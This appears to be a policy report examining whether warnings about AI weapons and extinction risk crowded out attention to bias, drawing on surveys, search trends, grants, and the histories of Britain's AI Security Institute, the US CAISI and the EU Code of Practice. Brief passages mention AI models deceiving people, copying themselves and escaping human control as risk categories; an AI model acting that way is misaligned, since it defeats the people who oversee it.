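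| June | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, although only the February one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The negative estimate comes from May, when people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower. Perhaps bias seems less serious to people who have just read about the end of humanity. The larger June study did not reproduce the drop. Its coefficient and P value imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among the Americans it sampled.

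However, the June study did not exactly repeat the May one. Half of the May participants were British, so the June result can't rule out that British readers reacted differently. Each participant in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in June rated them all. The impact question may also be a poor measure, because participants gave existential risks about the same impact as immediate ones, which is odd if they took the question to be about the scale of the harm.

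Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms. They rated AI as more capable of causing these than existential harms, and more likely to do so, even when they had just read the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

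The experiments are good evidence of how five headlines affect ordinary readers within minutes, but they cannot reproduce the effect of three years of speeches and news reports. They are also weaker evidence about the weapons frame, because the existential narrative they tested is about AI escaping human control. A warning about bioweapons might distract people more because it is more believable, or it might make other kinds of misuse easier to imagine.

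The control group also differs from a newspaper's readers because its members read nothing about AI. Comparing them with the existential-risk group therefore shows what happens when a frightening story is added. Critics are mostly concerned about substitution, in which an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about hiring bias. Readers might then lose interest in bias because they no longer hear about it, even if the extinction story did not directly reduce their concern.

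Participants could also give every danger a high score, whereas a legislator with one free slot in the calendar or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. The experiments recruited members of the public on Prolific, not officials or funders. A legislator might respond to the headlines just as these participants did and still put the weapons bill first.

### Searches, followers and grants

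Evidence from outside the laboratory shows some of what people and institutions did, but it cannot isolate the cause. Public attention to existential risk jumped between March and May 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. If this drew attention away from present harms, interest in those harms and support for the people working on them should have fallen soon afterward.

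Google searches for most AI ethics topics rose after the jump. Of the 14 topics, which included harms and the people and organizations known for working on them, 11 drew more searches than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the jump. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation and those for "algorithmic bias" by 0.5. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5, and two other topics fell slightly. But these are changes in absolute search levels, and AI as a whole was becoming more popular at the time.

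In a regression meant to control for general interest in AI, using searches from January 2022 onward, one standard deviation more interest in existential risk was associated with 0.3 less interest in copyright and 0.1 less in AI ethics. It was also associated with 0.3 more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and 0.4 more in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the extinction frame. The estimates for the other ten topics were indistinguishable from zero.

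These numbers measure effects only if nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search. That is implausible, because a single interview or product launch can lead people to search for several topics at once. "Copyright" is also a poor measure, since most people who search for it are not thinking about AI.

Several critics of the extinction frame, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023. This is evidence that critics did not lose their audience, but weaker evidence of interest in the harms they work on, because some new followers may have come for the dispute about extinction.

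The record of grants is short but more directly relevant, since crowding out would reduce funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, went from $1 million for three years to $1.1 million for two. The MacArthur Foundation gave the League $500,000 in 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say over what period.

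These grants make a sudden loss of funding very unlikely, but they do not rule out a slower one, since foundations take months to decide and may have planned the 2023 grants before the spring. Ford and MacArthur had also supported such work for years, so they were not the funders most likely to change their minds. A newer donor choosing between a group that works on bias and one that works on biosecurity would be a better test.

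The policy record from 2023 is mixed. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy technology, deepfakes and election interference after the alarm about extinction had spread. In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that talk of hypothetical existential harm shifts resources and legislative attention. She called President Biden's executive order, issued at the end of that month, "quite comprehensive". The British summit in November fits her warning better. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with topics related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses.

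The same worry has a longer history in environmental policy, where attention to climate change might have displaced attention to air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Over the last decade, exposure to outdoor air pollution has fallen in richer countries and barely changed in poorer ones. The fall in richer countries shows no sign of displacement, but pollution there might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention.

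All the figures on AI end in 2023, when the weapons frame was less than a year old, and most of them track the extinction frame. They can rule out an immediate collapse in attention to other harms, but few critics explicitly predicted one. To detect a gradual decline, a researcher would need to follow the same foundations through 2026, compare their grants for work on bias, surveillance and labor with their total giving on AI, and make similar comparisons for press coverage and research output.

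In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. People seem to have started looking up regulation because of a present harm, after more than two years of prominent warnings about catastrophe.

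### Which warnings people find compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages directly. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high score and measures how strong each message is relative to the others. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

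Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and the researchers thought current security worries had probably increased it. Respondents were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

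This result bears only indirectly on the distraction hypothesis, because nobody measured whether reading about weapons changed how people felt about jobs. If extinction warnings had dominated the public's idea of what is wrong with AI, they should have beaten a message about employment in a direct comparison, but they lost. The weapons frame also lost, but by less, so findings about extinction headlines may not carry over to warnings about pathogens.

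Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to three tendencies: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations come from general psychology, and the message test did not examine them separately. The researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on technology policy, and they want to mobilize the public for AI regulation. But their survey measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone later signed a petition or called a representative. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk of losing them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

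The test also left out discrimination and surveillance, two of the harms that critics say were crowded out. Inequality, the closest of the six themes to discrimination, did poorly. A civil rights group might therefore find that the public gives bias little weight, but this evidence would not show that the weapons frame was the cause.

Other polling shows that concern about everyday harms is widespread. A June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, found that 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. AI as a subject ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. Public worry about AI could therefore be broad but put little pressure on governments, and an official who neglected hiring bias would face little political backlash whether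 or not anyone had warned about bioweapons.

The strong form of the distraction hypothesis is probably false for the general public. The only randomized test found no consistent fall in concern about present harms, and people still find concerns about jobs and children more compelling than concerns about extinction or weapons. A weaker form remains possible, in which years of warnings about pathogens make people think bias is slightly less serious, or hear about it less often.

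### What experts fear most

Most voters rank AI low as an issue, and governments ask experts what to test and regulate, so experts' views matter more than the public's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds produced ratings of 24 risks over the following five years.

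For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Separately, every expert chose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns.

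| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% | Outside the top five |
| Inequality and unemployment | Outside the top five | Above 10% | 11% | Outside the top five |
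| Discrimination | Outside the top five | Above 5% | Above 5% | Outside the top five |

Weapons ranked at or near the top on every measure, but their lead was small. In severity they tied with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. The confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe from weapons (15.1 to 27.5 percent) largely overlaps with the one for concentration of power (12.1 to 24.8 percent). Almost three quarters of the experts did not name weapons among their top three concerns. Disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality were among the five most common choices.

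The figure for weapons also covers much more than the weapons frame does. Saeri and colleagues put biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in one category with malware and autonomous weapons, so an expert who chose it may have been thinking of hackers. Some concern about bioweapons probably went instead into the dangerous capabilities category, which includes a model's ability to help develop weapons, deceive people or copy itself. The published ratings do not isolate concern about pathogens in either category.

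Discrimination may have ranked lower partly because of the rating scale. Experts could rate a risk as catastrophic if it reached that level in any of ten kinds of harm, including deaths and financial loss. But for unequal treatment, the most direct harm from discrimination, the catastrophic level was systemic oppression worldwide. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture such thresholds for security threats than for slow social change. In their comments, experts still expressed concern about discrimination. One put a 70 percent probability on "substantial" harm from it and 30 percent on "severe" harm, the level just below catastrophic, citing the rapid spread of AI in hiring, credit, insurance and criminal justice. Another chose unequal performance across groups, fraud and the loss of shared reality as top concerns because all three were already happening.

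The panel is not a neutral sample of expert opinion. Some members volunteered, people who study AI risk tend to be more worried about it than others, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. The experts also answered only once, so the ranking can't show whether the weapons frame changed many minds or none. If the same people had also answered in 2022, a fall in the rank of discrimination as weapons rose would have suggested distraction. The experts had also been exposed to the same summits and warnings as everyone else, so the frame may partly explain their concern about weapons.

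The panel's answers rule out the possibility that experts think about little besides weapons. In late 2025, experts feared concentration of power about as much as weapons, and they rated the catastrophic potential of inequality and unemployment as similar to that of weapons once practical precautions were in place. If governments did much less about those harms than about weapons, the experts' priorities explain little of the difference.

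## Bias in the remits of government AI institutes

The history of a single office can sometimes show what officials gave up, which surveys of voters and experts cannot. In late 2023, while the weapons frame was spreading, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to study advanced models. Both institutes initially had some responsibility for bias as well as weapons, but they lost responsibility for bias early in 2025. Each had a limited staff and budget, so weapons work could have directly displaced work on bias.

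### The British remit of 2023

The British government launched its institute on November 2, 2023, at the end of the summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Dual-use capabilities were those that could help an attacker, for instance in biology, chemistry or acquiring weapons. Societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy, manipulation and trust in institutions. The institute might also develop ways to search training data for bias. It could supply evidence that a model was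 biased, but it had no regulatory powers to order anyone to fix it.

In its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would join as a research director to lead its societal work. In 2024 the government added a grant program designed to broaden the institute's remit to AI's effects on society as a whole, Computer Weekly reported. The call for proposals, which the AI Security Institute has kept on its website, welcomed work on misinformation and changes in the labor market.

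By 2024 the weapons frame had been prominent for a year, and the institute's societal research was still expanding. This counts against the simplest version of crowding out, in which the weapons frame deprives other research of resources. Societal research might still have expanded faster without that frame.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee on February 24, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse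 team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

Kyle (2025) presented this as continuity, writing in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement of the same day, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also insisted that its focus had been on security from the start. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a Fortune article, pointed out that the institute had also explicitly addressed societal questions, such as whether AI might reinforce biases when transport or emergency services use it, and had invited grant applications on them.

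Meyer is right that bias was part of the institute's remit. The government included it in the launch announcement and the list of evaluation priorities, and the institute hired a research director for the subject. The weaker claim that security always took up most of the institute's effort may still be true. Checking it would require knowing how many evaluators worked on bias before 2025. If there were only two or three, the renaming removed less work on bias than the 2023 documents suggest.

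Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected that the government had promised to tackle these risks through its AI institute and that it was now unclear who would. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact feared that decisions about training data would pass to the most powerful internet platforms.

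Kyle's letter contained an answer to Birtwistle. Kyle wrote that the department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption across the economy. By his account, the government was still working on bias, but in a different office.

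But those programs do a different job, at least as Kyle described them. The institute was particularly valuable because it tested the most advanced models from outside the companies. In 2023 the government had complained that most such testing took place inside the companies, and that neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results. A grant for a fairer recruitment tool may do a lot of good, but officials can't use it to learn whether a new frontier model treats people unequally. Unless the other programs gained similar access to models, the renaming left no one responsible for that part of the 2023 remit.

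### Why bias in particular

The institute kept funding some societal research after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications. The winners included projects on misinformation, privacy and risk training for union workers, but no project title mentioned bias or discrimination. Applicants may have submitted few good proposals on the subject, but the published list covers only the winners, so it can't settle the question. One of the misinformation projects dealt with false content during security incidents and the risk of public disorder, so topics with a security angle may have been more likely to win funding. However, a project on AI in wearable devices won a grant without such an angle. In 2026 the institute was still publishing research on human influence, including a paper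 on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

Neither ease of measurement nor a shortage of money explains this pattern well. Bias is easier to test than workers' skills, yet the work on skills survived. The 20 grants cost at most £4 million. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. An institute of that size could have afforded a small team on bias, although skilled evaluators may have been harder to find than money.

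Deregulation is a slightly more plausible explanation. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and the government announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time. However, because the institute cannot regulate, it places little burden on companies, so they had little to gain from removing bias from its remit.

Kyle's reasons favor the weapons frame, or at least a wider security frame that includes it. He put chemical and biological weapons first among the risks that justified the new name, and told the committee that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. Because the same letter puts weapons in and takes bias out, it comes close to the documentary evidence that a crowding-out claim needs. But there is no statement that weapons evaluators needed the time or posts of people working on bias.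 Kyle also kept loss of control, a risk that involves no weapon or criminal. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that dangers might come "from the models themselves", which corrected Meyer's impression that the institute had stopped looking at AI beyond human control. If the aim had been to make room for weapons, loss of control would have been an obvious thing to cut as well.

The remaining possibility is hostility to "woke" AI. Britain is an imperfect comparison with the United States here, even though the Labour government did not share that hostility. Meyer read the new mission as part of a strategy of aligning with President Trump. In the same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Kyle's pairing of bias with freedom of speech also follows an American conservative argument that correcting bias is a form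 of censorship. The 2023 evaluation priorities listed bias without mentioning free speech.

The evidence for American influence is timing and wording, and no published memorandum confirms it. Still, American influence explains why bias was dropped while research on workers, privacy and misinformation continued, which the weapons frame does not. The weapons frame probably made the decision easier to defend, because an institute that did not work on bias still had an obvious purpose, but it is a weaker explanation of why anyone wanted bias removed.

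### An order with both, and its revocation

The American sequence has more steps, and the effects on the two kinds of work often ran in parallel.

| Date | Step | Bias | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Included, under equity and civil rights | Included |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | Loses the order's support | Loses the order's support |
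| March 2025 | New agreement for research partners | "AI fairness" removed | "AI safety" removed |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Absent from the list of tasks | Named as a focus |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Tests of Chinese models for propaganda | Defensive measures |
| June 2026 | Officials stop CAISI's public reports | No return | Assessments no longer public |

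Biden's order led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Biden issued the order a few months after the briefing with the box of test tubes, when the weapons frame was still fresh in the White House. The order also covered civil rights, so the weapons frame did not crowd out that concern, at least in this document.

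The order's opponents objected to regulation and to "woke" AI, not to any neglect of civil rights or biosecurity. Six months before Trump took office, the Republican Party's 2024 platform, quoted by The National, promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. When Trump revoked the order, he also ended its weapons provisions, including the rule on screened DNA. A government that was sacrificing civil rights to make room for biosecurity would have kept those provisions. Trump's replacement order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

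Job cuts then threatened everyone at the institute, regardless of what they worked on. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* cites reports that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 employees, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. The institute had already lost its director, and the government had left its staff out of the delegation to Paris. Fortune (2025) said that gutting the institute would seem at odds with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing. Such cuts fit a general effort to shrink the government, and would have eliminated the weapons evaluators' jobs too.

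### The search for "harmful bias"

In early March 2025 NIST sent a revised research agreement to the roughly 200 outside partners in the institute's consortium. The previous version had strongly encouraged them to find and correct discrimination related to gender, race, age or economic inequality, according to Biometric Update. NIST removed "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It also cut the parts on tracing where content comes from and labeling synthetic content, according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED report reposted by EMEA Tribune.

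This step did the most direct damage to work on bias of any American step, and it is the one the weapons frame explains least well. The same edit removed the name of the catastrophic-risk advocates' own field, which would be unlikely if they had been winning a contest with fairness researchers. NIST kept bias as a category but changed its meaning from unequal treatment of people to political slant.

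Difficulty of measurement is no better as an explanation, because evaluators can measure bias even when people disagree about what a model should do about it. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, objects that the research NIST was discouraging is ordinary empirical work. She and her colleagues wrote to ChatGPT in ten varieties of English and compared the replies. For varieties other than standard American and British English, the replies were 25 percent worse for demeaning content, 15 percent worse for condescension and 19 percent worse for stereotyping. In another study, she and different colleagues asked image generators for pictures of people at work. Only 16 percent of the images of financial analysts included women, who hold 43.9 percent of such jobs in the United States.

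The opposition to bias research had its own history and organizations. On March 7, 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a legal group that campaigns for religious freedom and free speech, asked NIST for the institute's files under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted documents from January 2023 to January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, that contained terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias", or the word "bias" in the same paragraph as "AI" or "model". It also wanted the staff's correspondence with consortium members containing the same terms, none of which concerned weapons.

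To show public interest, the group cited a 2024 report by the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government. *Censorship's Next Frontier* accused federal officials of trying to control AI to suppress speech. The campaign was therefore under way before the change of government, and it opposed bias work itself. The request did not cause the new agreement, which NIST distributed at about the same time, and one letter from one group cannot show why officials acted. Still, the letter and the party platform together make it likely that bias work would have lost its place in 2025 even if no one had worried about chatbots and biological weapons.

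### From institute to center

In June 2025 Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its tasks, including voluntary testing agreements with AI developers and evaluations of foreign systems. Its national security work would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the list does not mention discrimination.

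NIST had dropped fairness three months before the statement, so the statement is not a clear case of weapons pushing out everything else. Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations" had gone on too long "under the guise of national security". Critics of the weapons frame say that security talk pushes other concerns aside, whereas Lutnick thought it had given them cover. He kept the security tests and discarded what he regarded as censorship. The weapons frame therefore helped shape the new center's work, but only after other motives had determined what to leave out.

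The word "demonstrable" suggests a preference for measurable risks, but Smith's results are demonstrable too. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes it still harder to believe that officials found bias too vague to test. The plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", according to a letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Testing whether a model repeats a party line is much like testing whether it demeans speakers of a dialect. In both cases, an evaluator sends the model many prompts and compares the answers. The government ordered such tests for a rival's models, which suggests that the national-security frame and domestic politics explain the neglect of other bias better than the focus on bioweapons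 does.

In 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the consortium's name. The National reports that the renamed AI Consortium will focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and that NIST tied the renaming to the Action Plan. A wish to promote the industry is enough to explain the change. NIST kept "fair with harmful bias managed" on its general AI web page as one characteristic of a trustworthy system, but it can do so without assigning any staff to work on bias.

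### A weapons tester without a director

CAISI did not clearly prosper in 2026, as it should have if weapons work had taken resources from work on bias. It continued testing, and Axios reported in May 2026 that it had expanded its collaborations with industry. But in April the White House had removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the *Washington Post*, officials had realized that he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told reporters that everyone had understood the appointment as temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The director of NIST then became acting head.

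CAISI was also short of money and influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and reports that the British institute had more than three times its staff. CAISI had apparently tested the model in question days before the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. A draft bill would have authorized $100 million for CAISI, but a House spending rule held a narrower bill to $20 million. The center had defenders in Congress, and its survival under a hostile administration may be evidence of wider support for testing. But its small budget is poor evidence that anyone moved money from fairness to biosecurity, unless the money went to another agency.

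In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the president's latest executive order on AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, explains that the order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests. That month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, defended the value of open findings in his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August Khanna complained that CAISI had also stopped publishing results on propaganda in Chinese models, so even the approved kind of bias test was no longer public.

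By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent head.

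Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national-security matter that needs discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He cited Trump's choice of the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's technology chief for leading roles in AI policy. Toh blames the national-security frame for the crowding out, rather than the weapons-of-mass-destruction frame. The framing he describes also cannot explain why fairness was dropped in the first place, since NIST had removed it from its research agreement about 19 months earlier. Secrecy could make fairness harder to restore, because officials who run classified tests do not have to explain publicly what they chose not to test. It has also kept weapons findings from the public, including biosecurity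 researchers who might have used them.

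## Bias and fundamental rights in what AI developers must assess and report

A government that does not test AI models for bias can still require their developers to do so. The European Union could do this through the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, which came into force in August 2024. Article 55 requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Act defines systemic risk in general terms and leaves a code of practice to identify the particular risks, so the code's drafters had to decide whether discrimination was one of them.

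Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups, according to a notice from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The code is voluntary, but *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) explains that a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. The code's list of risks therefore strongly influences what developers look for.

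### The list from draft to draft

CBRN weapons were on the compulsory list in every version, while discrimination was on it only in the first two.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 14, 2024 | CBRN, cyber offense, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
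| Second draft, December 19, 2024 | CBRN, cyber offense, loss of human oversight, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory, but only if illegal |
| Third draft, March 11, 2025 | CBRN, cyber offense, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final code, July 10, 2025 | CBRN, cyber offense, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Considered under fundamental rights, but systemic only if the company finds it so |

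The November draft included six risks, which the law firm Latham & Watkins lists. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, was already dissatisfied with that version. CDT (2024) asked the drafters to reconsider how they weighed the probability of theoretical risks against their potentially catastrophic scope. It also asked them to broaden the entry on discrimination and drop the qualifier "large-scale", and pointed to evidence of serious bias in existing models.

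The drafters instead narrowed the entry. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it covers only illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies. Examples include the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions and a biased model that passes the same illegal pattern into every product other companies build on it. The entry excludes deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. Signatories also had to consider a longer list of additional risks, including surveillance, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and environmental harm.

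In March 2025, the third draft of the code removed discrimination from the compulsory list and made the additional risks optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) describes the practical effects. A company had to define levels of severity for each compulsory risk, including one it would regard as unacceptable, and plan for withholding a model if its safeguards proved insufficient, but it did not have to do this for discrimination. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified, so they did not have to check whether it had left out bias.

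The final code is stricter than the March draft. Signatories identify systemic risks in two ways. One is to include the four risks that the code specifies. The other, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), is a structured process in which they list possible risks and then analyze the nature and sources of each. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organization ALLAI, explains that this list must draw on several types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

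A signatory must therefore at least consider discrimination, which the March draft had classed as a matter of fundamental rights. But it can conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model, which it cannot do for weapons. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, a company must then estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk before a release, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. A company that excludes discrimination at the start skips all of these steps for it.

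### The argument about high-impact capabilities

The legal case for the change rests on Article 3(65) of the Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a risk that weaker models pose equally is therefore not systemic, however serious it is.

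Suppose a weak model and a frontier model both rank women's job applications below men's. The discrimination isn't specific to the frontier model's advanced capabilities, because the weak model does it too. Now suppose only the frontier model can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a pathogen. That risk depends on the model's advanced capabilities, so it meets the definition. The strict reading therefore favors weapons over bias, even if the drafters consider both harms equally bad and have plenty of time for each.

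Critics rejected this reading, partly because the Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, mention harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Act as a staffer in the European Parliament, argue that systemic risk can also result from a model's wide adoption. The legislators who negotiated the Act made the same point in a letter to the Commission. Article 51 partly supports this argument, because it allows the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its impact as well as its capabilities.

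A weakness of the argument from adoption is that the definition mentions reach only as a reason why a risk has a significant impact on the European market. The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override its wording. The legislators' letter is good evidence of what they meant, but they could have written the definition differently.

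CDT also offers a better reply, which accepts the strict reading but disputes the facts. It cites research showing that making models larger can improve their understanding of African American English and also increase their prejudice against its speakers. If so, at least one kind of discrimination grows with capability, and a company can't dismiss it as a defect that weaker models share equally.

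The drafters also applied the definition more generously to manipulation than to discrimination. Weak models can write propaganda too, so the December draft covered only manipulation specific to capabilities such as autonomy and persuasion. The drafters could have narrowed the entry on discrimination in the same way, for example to hidden prejudice that appears or worsens as models grow. The legal argument is therefore a plausible reason to limit that entry, but not a sufficient reason to make all of it optional.

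### What other European law covers

The drafters also argued that other laws deal with these risks better, including the Act's own chapters on AI systems. A model is the underlying software a company trains, and a system is a finished product, such as a tool for ranking job applicants. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models. The division makes sense because a model may rank applicants fairly under one set of instructions and unfairly under another, and only the company that builds the tool knows which instructions it will use.

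Most of the Act's protections against discrimination apply to systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Providers of these systems must manage risks to fundamental rights and check their data for bias. Public authorities and some private organizations must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use one. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to an employer that rejects women because of a biased tool, whatever the code contains.

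CDT argues that these rules leave a gap between the model and the tool. The provider of a recruitment tool must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by supplying information about it. If the bias comes from a model that another company trained, redesigning the tool may not remove it. The rule on checking data for bias applies to the model's developer only if that developer also provides the tool. From the November draft on, the drafters asked developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but the European Commission's text of that draft reserved this information for regulators and did not require developers to share it with companies building on the model.

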